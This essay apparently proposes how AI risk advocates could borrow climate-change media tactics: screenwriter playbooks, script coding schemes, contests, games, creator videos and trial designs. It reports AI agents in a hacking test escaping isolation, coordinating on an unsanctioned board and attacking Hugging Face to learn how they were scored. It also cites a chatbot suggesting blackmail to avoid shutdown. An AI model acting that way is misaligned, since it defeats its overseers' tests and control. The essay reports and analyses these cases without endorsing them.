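Persuading people about climate change never stops being useful, because each further bit of warming does more harm. With AI, there might be something close to a deadline. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a date of about 2050.

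These dates are for different milestones. The institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) said 2047, both assuming this happens this century. AI could take over AI research long before it outperforms good lawyers, teachers and accountants at their jobs.

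But the choice of milestone explains only part of the gap, because the AI Futures authors also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, roughly as high a bar as the institute's. The institute polled its panel in April and May, before the events of the summer and autumn. Even so, the two groups seem to disagree a great deal about timing, though neither is forecasting the date of a catastrophe.

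The table applies the durations of some earlier projects to one starting in December 2026. The last row is an assumption.

| Project | Time taken | Finished, if begun in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Madam Secretary* episode on killer robots, from the campaigners' visit to broadcast | 4 months | April 2027 |
| Arizona State University's 2020 story contest, from announcement to anthology | 14 months | February 2028 |
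| Good Energy, from its launch to its playbook | 33 months | September 2029 |
| A new television series, from pitch to broadcast | 36 months | December 2029 |

If the 2027 forecast is right, only the first of these would reach anyone before AI can do the work of the best AI researchers. If 2050 is closer to correct, there is time for all of them, and for a slow change in norms like the one Brazilian telenovelas may have caused. Time would be the most important difference between AI catastrophe and climate change if anyone could be sure of the earlier date.

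Projects that take a long time to make also become dated. A 2025 LessWrong post called for a blockbuster that would begin with that year's chatbots. If a studio had started on it immediately, the film would still be in production and its opening would already be out of date.

A late story could still be useful. Governments would still have to decide how to respond after AI that can do AI research arrived, and public pressure might matter as much in 2029 as in 2027. The forecast also makes an exception for a deliberate slowdown, which some advocates are campaigning for. If they got one, slower entertainment projects would have more time.

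### What a character can do about AI

After bringing up *Terminator*, Theusch said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." It is hard to think of a small act that would prove him wrong. Miguel Sabido's viewers could join a reading class, and Jay Winsten's could choose a sober driver. A character in a climate story can order the vegetarian dish, and so can the viewer. The nearest equivalent for AI would be giving up chatbots, but a few thousand viewers doing so wouldn't stop a company from training its next model.

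Climate stories have the advantage that personal actions, such as using a refillable water bottle, are easy to put on screen. This advantage is smaller than it seems, because few viewers can believe that such actions solve the problem. *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (Kennedy and Pula, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,524 adults. Among those who thought climate change was doing at least some harm in the US, most said that large companies and the federal government could do a lot about it, but far fewer said the same of ordinary Americans.

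A character can do a lot about AI if she has the right job. An engineer can report a frightening test result that her managers want to hide. A hospital director can refuse to install a system that the doctors can't override. These are good scenes because the character has something to lose, but very few viewers will ever be in her position.

Nearly every adult viewer can vote or write to a legislator, and the stricter AI rules they would likely ask for are popular. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71% preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails on AI. In the pollster's survey on AI, 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed. Like the designated driver, a character who asked a candidate about such standards would annoy few people.

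It is doubtful that viewers would copy her. The *Madam Secretary* episode "Night Watch" showed the public winning safer nuclear rules, but it had no detectable effect on viewers' willingness to take political action. Voters may also not know whom to choose. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 39% of adults trust neither party to handle AI well. Without a simple act to promote, advocates can't closely copy the health campaigns, though they can still use stories to inform people or change their priorities.

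### Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe

Writers of climate stories can draw on weather that viewers remember. In 2012, 2016 and 2017, clear majorities of Americans reported an unusually warm winter. According to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S*, the share who worried a great deal about global warming rose by at least five percentage points from the year before in each of those years. Three winters are too few to prove that the weather caused the increases, but viewers at least had the weather to remember. They have no comparable memories of AI catastrophe. Most people know AI from asking a chatbot for help, which may make the danger harder to believe.

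In a discussion of polling published by The Argument, Kobe Yank-Jacobs asked what would make the danger matter more to voters. He said he worried that "the answer to that question is a crisis." Fiction is one of the few ways to give people some of the experience of a crisis without an actual one, as *The Day After* did with nuclear war.

Writers now have some real events to work from. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored, which anyone who has taken an exam can understand and which involves no hatred of humans.

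Events like this let AI risk advocates argue from realism, which is the best argument climate advocates have. A story set in the present can include an AI that breaks out of a test, because that has happened. But unlike a heat wave, this break-in takes several sentences about testing and isolation to explain before an audience can see why it matters. It also didn't end in catastrophe, so some viewers may conclude that people can handle such things, as some may have after the near miss in "Night Watch".

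The lack of experience with AI catastrophe affects the material AI risk advocates can offer writers more than their methods of outreach. They can still brief writers and arrange expert advice, but they have one year's incidents to draw on, while climate advocates have decades of fires and floods.

### Writers have their own quarrel with AI

Unlike climate change, AI can write a screenplay, and much of Hollywood regards it first as a threat to its own work. The Ankler's *First Look* reports that a group of filmmakers, actors, studio executives and technologists has met privately since November 2023, soon after that year's strikes, to discuss how the industry should use AI. The producer Kathleen Kennedy and Susan Ruskin, dean of the American Film Institute, organised the meetings. Many participants still don't want their names made public.

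In 2026 the group expanded to about 120 people for an event and released its first paper. The paper distinguishes footage that artists make by closely directing AI tools from footage that a machine generates from a prompt. It leaves training data, consent, licensing and the effect on jobs for separate discussion. It uses "human control" to mean an artist's control over an image, while weapons campaigners and AI risk advocates mean other things by the phrase. An adviser who talks to screenwriters about "keeping humans in control" could easily win their agreement without realizing that they understand the phrase differently.

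Some productions have taken a position on AI in their credits. The horror film *Heretic* (2024) ends with a statement that its makers used no generative AI, and the series *Pluribus* (2025) ends with "This show was made by humans."

This hostility should help AI risk advocates reach writers. Climate consultants have had to persuade writers that their subject belongs in a script, while these advocates will find writers who already think about AI and distrust the companies that build it. But many of those writers will want to tell stories about losing work to AI, and audiences may want the same. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years. Theusch's biggest worry was a line of self-driving trucks on the interstate, not robots with guns. The prize-winning novel *Hum* starts from the same fear.

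A story about work can become one about loss of control. If a company replaces the engineers who ran its power grid with AI, there may be nobody left who can run the grid by hand, and switching off the AI becomes far more dangerous. An advocate could suggest this plot to a writer whose script is already about the layoffs.

A harder problem is that AI risk advocates may sound like AI companies. To a sceptical writer, someone who says AI will soon be cleverer than everyone is repeating the companies' sales pitch and adding a warning. Climate advocates haven't had this problem, because oil companies don't promote their products by saying how much they could warm the planet.

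### Studios' ties to AI companies, and the money behind hopeful films

Oil and gas companies have paid for influence on screen, but they don't run Hollywood studios. Amazon makes films, television and AI models, so a potential buyer of an AI drama has a direct interest in how AI is portrayed. Outsiders can't see how much that interest affects the scripts it buys.

Google has gone into film more deliberately. Its *A short film program to explore AI on screen* announced AI on Screen, an 18-month programme with the talent management company Range Media Partners to commission short films about people and AI. The partners hope to turn some into features. The first two don't sound like advertisements. In *Sweetwater*, the son of a dead celebrity visits his childhood home and discovers a startling AI, and in *Lucid* a desperate couple risk everything on a device for sharing dreams. But TechSpot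 reports that Google also sees 100 Zeros, its wider film venture with Range, as a chance to show technology in a positive light, which TechSpot calls "a little propaganda-like".

The Future Vision XPRIZE seeks hopeful films much more openly. In *Peter Diamandis offers $3.5 million to filmmakers*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes that Diamandis, the founder of the XPRIZE Foundation, is tired of films like *Terminator* and *Ex Machina* and wants more like *Star Trek*. Entrants submitted trailers or short films of up to three minutes. Google is the competition's "creative technology partner", and XPRIZE's *Lights, Camera, Moonshot* names the software company Salesforce as the main sponsor. Moonshots (2026) lists the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz among the backers of the event where the finalists competed. The $3.5 million on offer is about 60 times the prize money in the Blue Sky script contest.

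*The Gifted* won the Future Vision XPRIZE over more than 2,500 other entries, according to Mega (2026) in *AI-Made Sci-Fi Project The Gifted Wins $2.5M Future Vision XPRIZE*. Its creator, who goes by Jeff Synthesized, made the trailer with AI and gets $100,000 and a $2.5 million investment towards a feature film. In the story, an 11-year-old boy rebuilds his dead mother from her texts, voice and diary, and his creation starts to affect the world in unexpected ways. *Filmmaker Jeff Synthesized Wins Future Vision XPRIZE With 'The Gifted'* (2026) adds that it spreads across the town's networks and quietly cares for everyone. An AI risk advocate could use nearly the same plot, since the ending is happy only because the system that spread through the town turns out to be kind.

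One argument for hopeful stories about AI is that people's expectations may affect how an AI behaves. This argument has no parallel in climate, because the weather doesn't respond to what people believe about it. Scientific American describes an MIT Media Lab study in which users who expected a chatbot to be manipulative tended to get the behaviour they expected. The study is a reason for some care about what people learn from fiction, but it concerned conversations with chatbots and falls well short of showing that frightening films make advanced AI more dangerous.

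The industry's money may achieve less than one would expect from the amounts involved. A budget of $2.5 million is small for a feature film, and 74% of the Americans Quinnipiac polled had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Writers have doubts too. Thickstun came to the Stanford workshop wanting more hopeful stories about technology, but someone told him it's hard to write them without feeling like a shill for big business. He now thinks that forcing hope into a story that doesn't lead there produces propaganda. Writers would presumably feel the same about an advocate who insisted on a catastrophe. Sophie Barthes, the filmmaker he worked with, wanted "truthful stories" more than hopeful ones, a preference that advocates on either side would find hard to dispute.

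The money affects where advocates should take a story and how carefully they should disclose their own funding. They can still use all of the climate tactics, and most writers don't depend on Google.

### Experts disagree about the size and timing of the danger

Experts agree much less about AI catastrophe than about the cause of climate change. Almost all climate scientists agree that human activity is the main cause of global warming, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change publishes long assessments of the evidence. A screenwriter who consults two AI experts may hear from one that the next year or two could decide everything, and from the other that the danger is decades away or exaggerated. Writers want facts from someone without an agenda, but what they hear about AI depends largely on which expert they ask.

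Scientific consensus has helped climate advocates less than one might expect. Kennedy and Pula report that only 48% of Americans think the Earth is warming mostly because of human activity, a share that has stayed close to half since 2016.

Disagreement is also easier to dramatise than agreement. Two scientists who draw opposite conclusions from the same test result give a writer a scene. The team behind "Night Watch" consulted experts on both sides of nuclear policy, and AI advisers could do the same, as long as they kept what has happened (agents have broken out of tests) separate from what some people predict. Disagreement among experts affects who should advise screenwriters and how they should talk, but not which kinds of outreach are worth trying.

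### Views on AI split less by party

Americans' views on climate depend heavily on their politics, which is one reason networks were nervous about the subject. Their views on AI are much less partisan. AP-NORC found that about eight in ten adults want the government to make human control of AI a high priority, with similar shares among Democrats and Republicans. YouGov (2026) found that majorities of both parties think AI is moving too fast, and found the same in a July poll. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) shows a wider partisan gap on how serious the risks are.

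| Opinion | Poll, 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government does too little about climate change | Kennedy and Pula, March | 87% | 31% | 56 |
| The effects of global warming have begun | Gallup, March | 82% | 28% | 54 |
| AI is developing too fast | YouGov, May | 77% | 68% | 9 |
| AI is developing too fast | YouGov, July | 68% | 56% | 12 |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September | 76% | 54% | 22 |
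| The risks of AI are very serious | YouGov, September | 53% | 29% | 24 |

Neither party has a large lead in public trust on AI. AP-NORC found that 23% of adults trust the Democrats more on the issue and 21% trust the Republicans more. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a New York Times/Siena poll that gave the Republicans a small lead. For now, an AI storyline should therefore be less likely than a climate one to put off half the audience. That makes executives easier to persuade, but it hardly changes what advocates would ask for, since the climate playbook already advises writers not to preach.

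This advantage may not last. The rise in the "too fast" gap from May to September is weak evidence, because the last figure comes from a different pollster. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* is better evidence, because it compares ideological groups over time. Since 2023, the share concerned that AI would end humanity has risen from 42% to 61% among liberals and gone from 45% to 44% among conservatives.

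Climate opinion was once less divided by party. In 2001, according to Gallup, 72% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans blamed human pollution for rising temperatures. That 20-point gap has since grown to 62 points.

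## Climate tactics applied to AI risk, one by one

Expert consulting and companion videos carry over to AI risk almost unchanged. The keyword count doesn't carry over at all, and the other climate tactics need changes.

| Tactic | AI version | Step in the chain of influence | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playbook | A free guide to how people could lose control of AI | Outreach to script | With changes |
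| Expert consulting | Free briefings arranged by someone writers already trust | Outreach to script | As it stands |
| Keyword count | A search of scripts for "artificial intelligence" | Checks what reaches the screen | No |
| Two-question test | New questions, asked only of films with an AI in them | Checks what reaches the screen | With changes |
| Fiction contests | A call for stories about gradual loss of control, with a producer among the judges | Outreach to script | With changes |
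| Game events | A purpose-built game about handing over control | Screen to beliefs | Short events no, whole games with changes |
| Companion videos | Online creators' videos, released with a film or episode | Screen to beliefs | As it stands, if creators disclose who paid |

### The playbook and the consultants

Good Energy can tell writers to include climate in any story, but a guide to AI has to replace the picture of AI that writers already have. *The Future is Now* (Korobkova, Giaccardi Vargas and colleagues, 2026), a study from USC's Norman Lear Center, draws on interviews with ten television writers and producers, mostly from medical shows. The interviewees expected most AI storylines to be negative, partly because a "hero doctor" fighting an "evil AI" fits easily into their shows.

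An AI playbook would therefore need to offer a different plot that fits the same show. Suppose a hospital buys an AI to free up beds and judges it by how many it frees. The AI starts sending patients home too early. When a doctor objects, the managers find that they have laid off everyone who could assign beds by hand. The doctor is still the hero, and nobody has to believe in an evil machine. The harm is far smaller than in an AI catastrophe, but people lose control in much the same way.

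The guide doesn't need to restrict how characters talk about AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave Americans articles that described AI either in human terms, such as how it "thinks", or in mechanical ones. The wording made no substantial difference to readers' views. Years of television might have more effect than written articles read in one sitting, but it would still be a mistake to annoy screenwriters by objecting to words like "wants".

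Consulting needs less adaptation, because a writer with a question about AI needs the same kind of help as a writer with a question about heat stroke. Hollywood, Health & Society is the natural broker, since writers already call it. The people Korobkova and colleagues interviewed found advice from advocacy groups useful, as long as it suited their show. But the programme had helped to recruit them, so they were probably more open to such advice than most writers. Interviewees who worked on streaming shows or ran established ones said their executives tolerated more risk than executives at broadcast networks did, so an AI adviser should start with people in those positions.

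Money is a smaller obstacle than it looks. The Future of Life Institute's earlier grant to the programme was $170,000. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that the institute plans to spend $100,000 a month on online creators. Less than two months of that spending would cover an equal grant devoted to loss of control.

### What a script search returns

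Korobkova and colleagues also applied the climate study's method to the future of medicine. They searched 53,508 English-language scripts from 2016 to 2022 for 41 terms such as "stem cell" and "clinical trial". At least one term appeared in 1,310 scripts, or 2.45%.

They didn't check whether the mentions related to medicine. The count includes "misinformation" in *Ford v Ferrari*, a film about car racing, and "neural network" in *The Big Bang Theory*. They counted the audience even more loosely. An episode with a million viewers and five mentions counts as five million views, which helps explain how total views passed three billion.

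A separate search of Spanish-language television included the phrase "artificial intelligence", and the counts varied widely. On five broadcast networks, it was the most common search term, with 74 of 179 mentions in a year. Thirteen of those 74 came from the telenovela *El Amor No Tiene Receta* ("Love Has No Recipe"). The phrase came up only twice in a year of Netflix's Spanish-language originals.

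The English results also show how easily an advocate who began outreach in 2020 could have claimed credit for a rise the following year. The share of scripts with a medical term was 2.3% from 2016 to 2020, rose to 3.6% in 2021, and fell to 2.6% in 2022. The researchers suggest that news about public health emergencies may explain the peak.

For AI, a rise in the count would also mean little because the subject is already common. Stat Significant, a data newsletter, used a model to sort more than 24,000 film summaries and found an AI character in nearly 15% of this decade's mainstream films. That figure includes friendly robots and virtual assistants.

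### A coding scheme for AI stories

A better measure would have people watch a sample of films and episodes and answer fixed questions about each. The draft below separates three things that a word search mixes together: whether the story has an AI in it (presence), whether the AI behaves for believable reasons (accuracy), and whether the story is about an AI catastrophe (relevance). The examples are *Terminator 2*, in which Skynet starts a nuclear war, and *Her*, in which a lonely man falls in love with Samantha, his computer's operating system.

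| Part | Question | *Terminator 2* | *Her* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Does an AI do things that no person has approved one by one? | Yes | Yes |
| Presence | Does a character describe AI as dangerous? | Yes | No |
| Accuracy | Did people give the AI the access that makes it powerful? | Yes | Yes |
| Accuracy | Does the story explain its behaviour without hatred or a sudden awakening? | No | Yes |
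| Accuracy | Does it resist when someone tries to switch it off? | Yes | Nobody tries |
| Relevance | Does it cause or threaten very large harm? | Yes | No |
| Relevance | Do people lose control of it or misuse it? | Yes | Arguable |
| Relevance | Does anyone try to prevent harm by changing how people build or use it? | Yes | No |

A word search would treat the two films alike, but only *Terminator 2* is relevant under this scheme. It also does better on accuracy than its reputation suggests. Its one failure is that Skynet becomes dangerous on the night it becomes self-aware. An engineer in the film, Miles Dyson, agrees to destroy his own research once he learns what it will lead to.

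Coders would disagree about *Her*, in which all the operating systems leave together at the end and their owners can't stop them. One coder could reasonably call that a loss of control, and another could say that nobody was trying to control them. The instructions should settle this in advance, for instance by counting any important act that the AI's owners had no power to stop as a loss of control. *Her* would then get a "yes" on that question but still not count as relevant, because the only harm is heartbreak.

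The scheme also needs rules about which machines count. SocietyByte's *Threat, liberation and relationship* (2024) describes a book by Nadine Hammele that used a narrow definition and left out films with cyborgs or alien robots. That definition, applied strictly, would exclude *Terminator 2*, whose robot calls itself a cybernetic organism. It is safer to exclude individual machines than whole films, and to answer the scheme's questions about the AI that poses the main threat, which in this film is Skynet.

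Coders should work from a random sample. For a closer study of clinical trials, Korobkova and colleagues picked the 100 films and episodes that used the phrase most often. This method finds rich examples but is a poor way to learn about the typical mention. A model could first sort plot summaries, as Stat Significant did, and people could then watch a random selection of the stories it flagged, plus some it didn't.

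### Checking that coders agree

Two people should code at least 50 of the same stories without consulting each other. The usual measure of their agreement is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0. Researchers commonly want at least 0.80 and treat anything below 0.67 as unreliable.

Suppose the coders disagree about five of the 50 stories, or 10%. If half of all answers are "yes", chance would produce disagreement about half the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.50, or 0.80. If only a tenth of answers are "yes", chance disagreement is just 18%, and alpha falls to about 0.45, even though the coders disagreed just as often. AI catastrophes will be rare in most samples, so the 50 stories should be chosen to include plenty of them. The USC team couldn't calculate agreement on whether patients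 had a disability, because none of the patients in its double-coded episodes did.

After two months of training, nine students in that study agreed well on whether an episode portrayed a clinical trial as untrustworthy (0.91), but much less well on how trustworthy it was (0.64). This is why the draft scheme uses yes-or-no questions. But agreement was only 0.46 on another yes-or-no question, whether an episode showed any "social barriers to care", presumably because the phrase can mean so many things. "Very large harm" would have the same weakness unless the instructions gave a threshold, such as 10,000 deaths.

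### New questions for the two-question test

A film would pass a direct AI version of the Climate Reality Check if AI exists in its story and a character knows it. Nearly every film about a robot would pass, so the test would produce few of the failures that bring the climate test its publicity.

An AI version could apply two harder questions, and only to films that contain an AI. Does the AI cause or threaten serious harm while doing what people built it to do? Does a character understand why the AI is hard to stop? These questions would favor stories about a badly chosen goal over stories about a machine that becomes conscious and angry, and a journalist could answer them after one viewing.

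The test would work poorly on Oscar nominees. If 15% of films have an AI, only two or three of 16 eligible nominees would have one. A study the size of Colby's, with 250 popular films over ten years, would include about 38, enough to estimate a rough pass rate but not a yearly trend. The full coding scheme measures progress better, and the test is mainly useful for getting press coverage.

### Contests and games

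A contest suits AI risk better than most tactics because it is quick. Existential Hope has been running a $10,000 prize for memes, threads and videos under two minutes, which people can make in an afternoon. Its theme is a realistic, hopeful future, which may include humanity overcoming a big risk. One criterion is "optimism & accuracy", so an accurate but worrying entry would presumably lose marks.

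AI risk advocates should change the brief to ask writers to show how people came to depend on a system, and the last moment when someone could have stopped it. This allows a happy ending but doesn't require one. Advocates should also arrange a route to production beforehand, which the Blue Sky contest lacked. Mega reports that the main prize in the film contest *The Gifted* won was an equity investment in the feature, so the organisers have a financial reason to see the film finished. Few AI risk groups could invest $2.5 million, but an agreement with a producer to read the finalists would cost almost nothing.

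Short events in existing games are a poor fit, because AI risk has no equivalent of paying for trees. A purpose-built game is more promising. The player might run a city and hand one service after another to an AI that does each job better and more cheaply. Rival cities do the same, so a player who refuses falls behind. Later the AI makes a choice the player dislikes, and taking a service back requires staff who left long ago. Players who kept some staff could recover, so the lesson would be about preparation rather than doom. Researchers could test the game the way Oxford researchers tested *Pecking Orders*, by randomly giving some players a version in which the AI always hands control back.

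### Companion videos and the Frame Fellowship

AI risk advocates have already gone further with online video than with any other tactic here. Most of their videos stand alone, but the same creators could make companion videos for a drama. A creator can respond to a film or an incident within days, while a new series takes years to make.

The Frame Fellowship, which trains creators to cover AI, held its first session in San Francisco from January to March 2026. Its original advertisement offered flights, housing, meals and a stipend. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the fellows included former climate activists and a recent convert from BookTok, the part of TikTok devoted to books. For eight weeks, 60% of their posts had to be about AI's effects on society, which could include job losses as well as catastrophe.

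In *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, the programme's co-founder reports that 11 fellows, chosen from more than 150 applicants, made over 260 pieces of content with an estimated seven million views. Afterwards, 60% of the fellows received funding or contracts from groups such as the Future of Life Institute and the British campaign group ControlAI. The co-founder also says that one fellow's video about SB 1047, a California AI bill, became required material in a policy course at Berkeley.

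None of this measures whether anyone changed their mind. Seven million views over 260 pieces is about 27,000 each, and a view of a short clip may last only a few seconds. One of the programme's stated lessons was to "optimize for inputs, not outcomes". This makes sense for new creators, who learn by making more videos, but a funder deciding whether to pay for another session needs to know the outcomes.

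Sponsoring established creators may be a cheaper way to reach people. ControlAI's own YouTube videos had just over 8,000 views in total across 2025 and early 2026, while one episode it sponsored on the popular science channel SciShow had 1.8 million. Four such episodes would match the whole fellowship in views. An argument for the fellowship is that it produces people who keep making videos. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators*, an earlier proposal, estimated that each dollar spent on AI safety videos buys about 120 minutes of viewing, which is impressive value if the videos have any effect on viewers.

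A second group of 14 fellows worked from September to mid-November 2026, and the organisers don't appear to have published results yet. *Meet the Fellows* lists a former public narrative lead of the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group, who co-wrote viral advertisements and trained hundreds of spokespeople there. Several fellows were due to work with AI safety organisations. The Center for AI Safety (2026) announced three more initiatives in October, aimed at creators and the music industry among others.

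### Objections to paying for the message

Critics object to the funding of AI risk advocacy for nearly opposite reasons. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" of turning Americans against AI. The blog fromjason.xyz, objecting to Hank Green's videos about AI risk, calls the Center for AI Safety a billionaire-funded lobbying group whose aims happen to suit OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The Philadelphia Inquirer's article quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, who says in response that advocates aren't raising the alarm to help the companies, though he thinks many advocates may be too cosy with them.

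Viewers may also not know who paid the creator. WIRED (2026) found that Build American AI, a pro-industry group, was sending creators sample lines such as "I just learned that China is trying really hard to beat the US". Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers who had probably taken money to promote mostly pro-industry articles, usually without saying so. Model Republic is linked to the Midas Project, which was due to host a Frame fellow, so it also has a side in this dispute. The Future of Life Institute's stated policy is better. Its *Digital Media Accelerator*, which funds creators, requires them to disclose its support "in a manner appropriate for their platform". The rule is good but loosely worded, and a disclosure spoken at the start of a video would be clearer than one in the description.

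Payment may also distort the content. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI risk, made a video about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail in the research paper, and then it drew ten million views. Creators who earn money or grants by the view will keep looking for the most frightening detail.

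The organisers reply that the public doesn't know about the danger and gets its information from creators. Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, calls this a "massive awareness gap". That is a fair reason to reach people through creators, but it doesn't address the worry about hidden payment or exaggeration. Green's reply is better. He said he wants viewers to hear a range of views, and that he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us. A sponsor that lets a creator say this in public is harder to accuse of buying opinions.

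### Sizing a trial

The next AI storyline should be tested with a randomised trial, because a survey before and after isn't enough. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found that, at a Harvard event on AI risk, the audience's median estimate of the risk of extinction or similar disaster, if development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. Without a comparison group, the study can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering questions about AI risk alongside other people who had come to hear about it.

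The trial needs four groups: one watches the AI episode, one watches a companion video, one watches both, and one watches an unrelated episode of the same show. The published comparison for *Don't Look Up* had no video-only group. A fifth group could watch a story about a robot uprising, to test whether the *Terminator* films help or harm the cause.

The number of people in each group depends on the smallest standardised effect (*d*) worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the formula is:

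people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² = 15.7 ÷ *d*²

The results in the table are rounded. The last column allows for the 28% of participants who dropped out of the Indonesian climate trial within five months.

| Smallest effect to detect | People per group | Four groups | To recruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28, the pooled average for attitudes | 200 | 800 | 1,100 |
| 0.20 | 400 | 1,600 | 2,200 |
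| 0.14, the weakest clear effect on opinion in Indonesia | 800 | 3,200 | 4,400 |
| 0.10 | 1,600 | 6,400 | 8,900 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. Groups of 800 seem a reasonable compromise, because climate stories have mostly moved opinions by 0.14 to 0.21. That size would also give a good chance of detecting whether the drama increased the video's effect by 0.2.

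Choosing what to measure is harder. Nearly three quarters of Americans already say that AI threatening human survival concerns them at least somewhat, so a simple question about concern leaves little room to rise. But research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists, found that the public ranks this danger lowest among its worries about AI, according to the article in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The trial should measure several things:

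- **Priority:** where people rank loss of control among other problems, including other problems with AI.
- **Explanation:** how they think an AI disaster might happen, in their own words. Coders who don't know what each person watched would sort answers about hateful robots from answers about people losing control.
- **Belief:** whether they agree that humans may one day be unable to turn advanced AI off. Hou and colleagues used this statement, and a separate group in their trial that read articles about AI's dangers shifted its views substantially.
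- **Action:** whether they use a link to write to their legislator.

Feeling that a danger is close doesn't replace any of these. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write a story with an AI's help about how a disaster they had never experienced would affect their own lives. Some comparison groups read an expert's story on the same topic, and others used the same tool to write about something unrelated. Cuts in science funding and a cyberattack on satellites both felt closer after the exercise than after the expert's story, by almost the same amount (0.36 and 0.38). Yet policy attitudes moved by only 0.16 on science funding, compared with 0.54 on satellites.

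Detecting a change in action requires the largest groups. If 2% of the comparison group wrote to a legislator and the episode doubled that to 4%, the trial would need about 1,140 people per group to have the same 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% would take about 3,800 per group. With 800 per group, the trial could miss even a doubling, so a null result on letters would be weak evidence that the episode had no effect on them.

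Researchers should ask the questions a week before viewing, hidden among others on unrelated subjects, and again straight afterwards, two weeks later and five months later. The early survey makes the estimates more precise by accounting for what each person already thought, and the week's gap gives people time to forget the questions. To guard against false positives, researchers should choose one main outcome in advance. The best choice is priority at two weeks, when the excitement of the episode should have worn off and most participants should still be answering.
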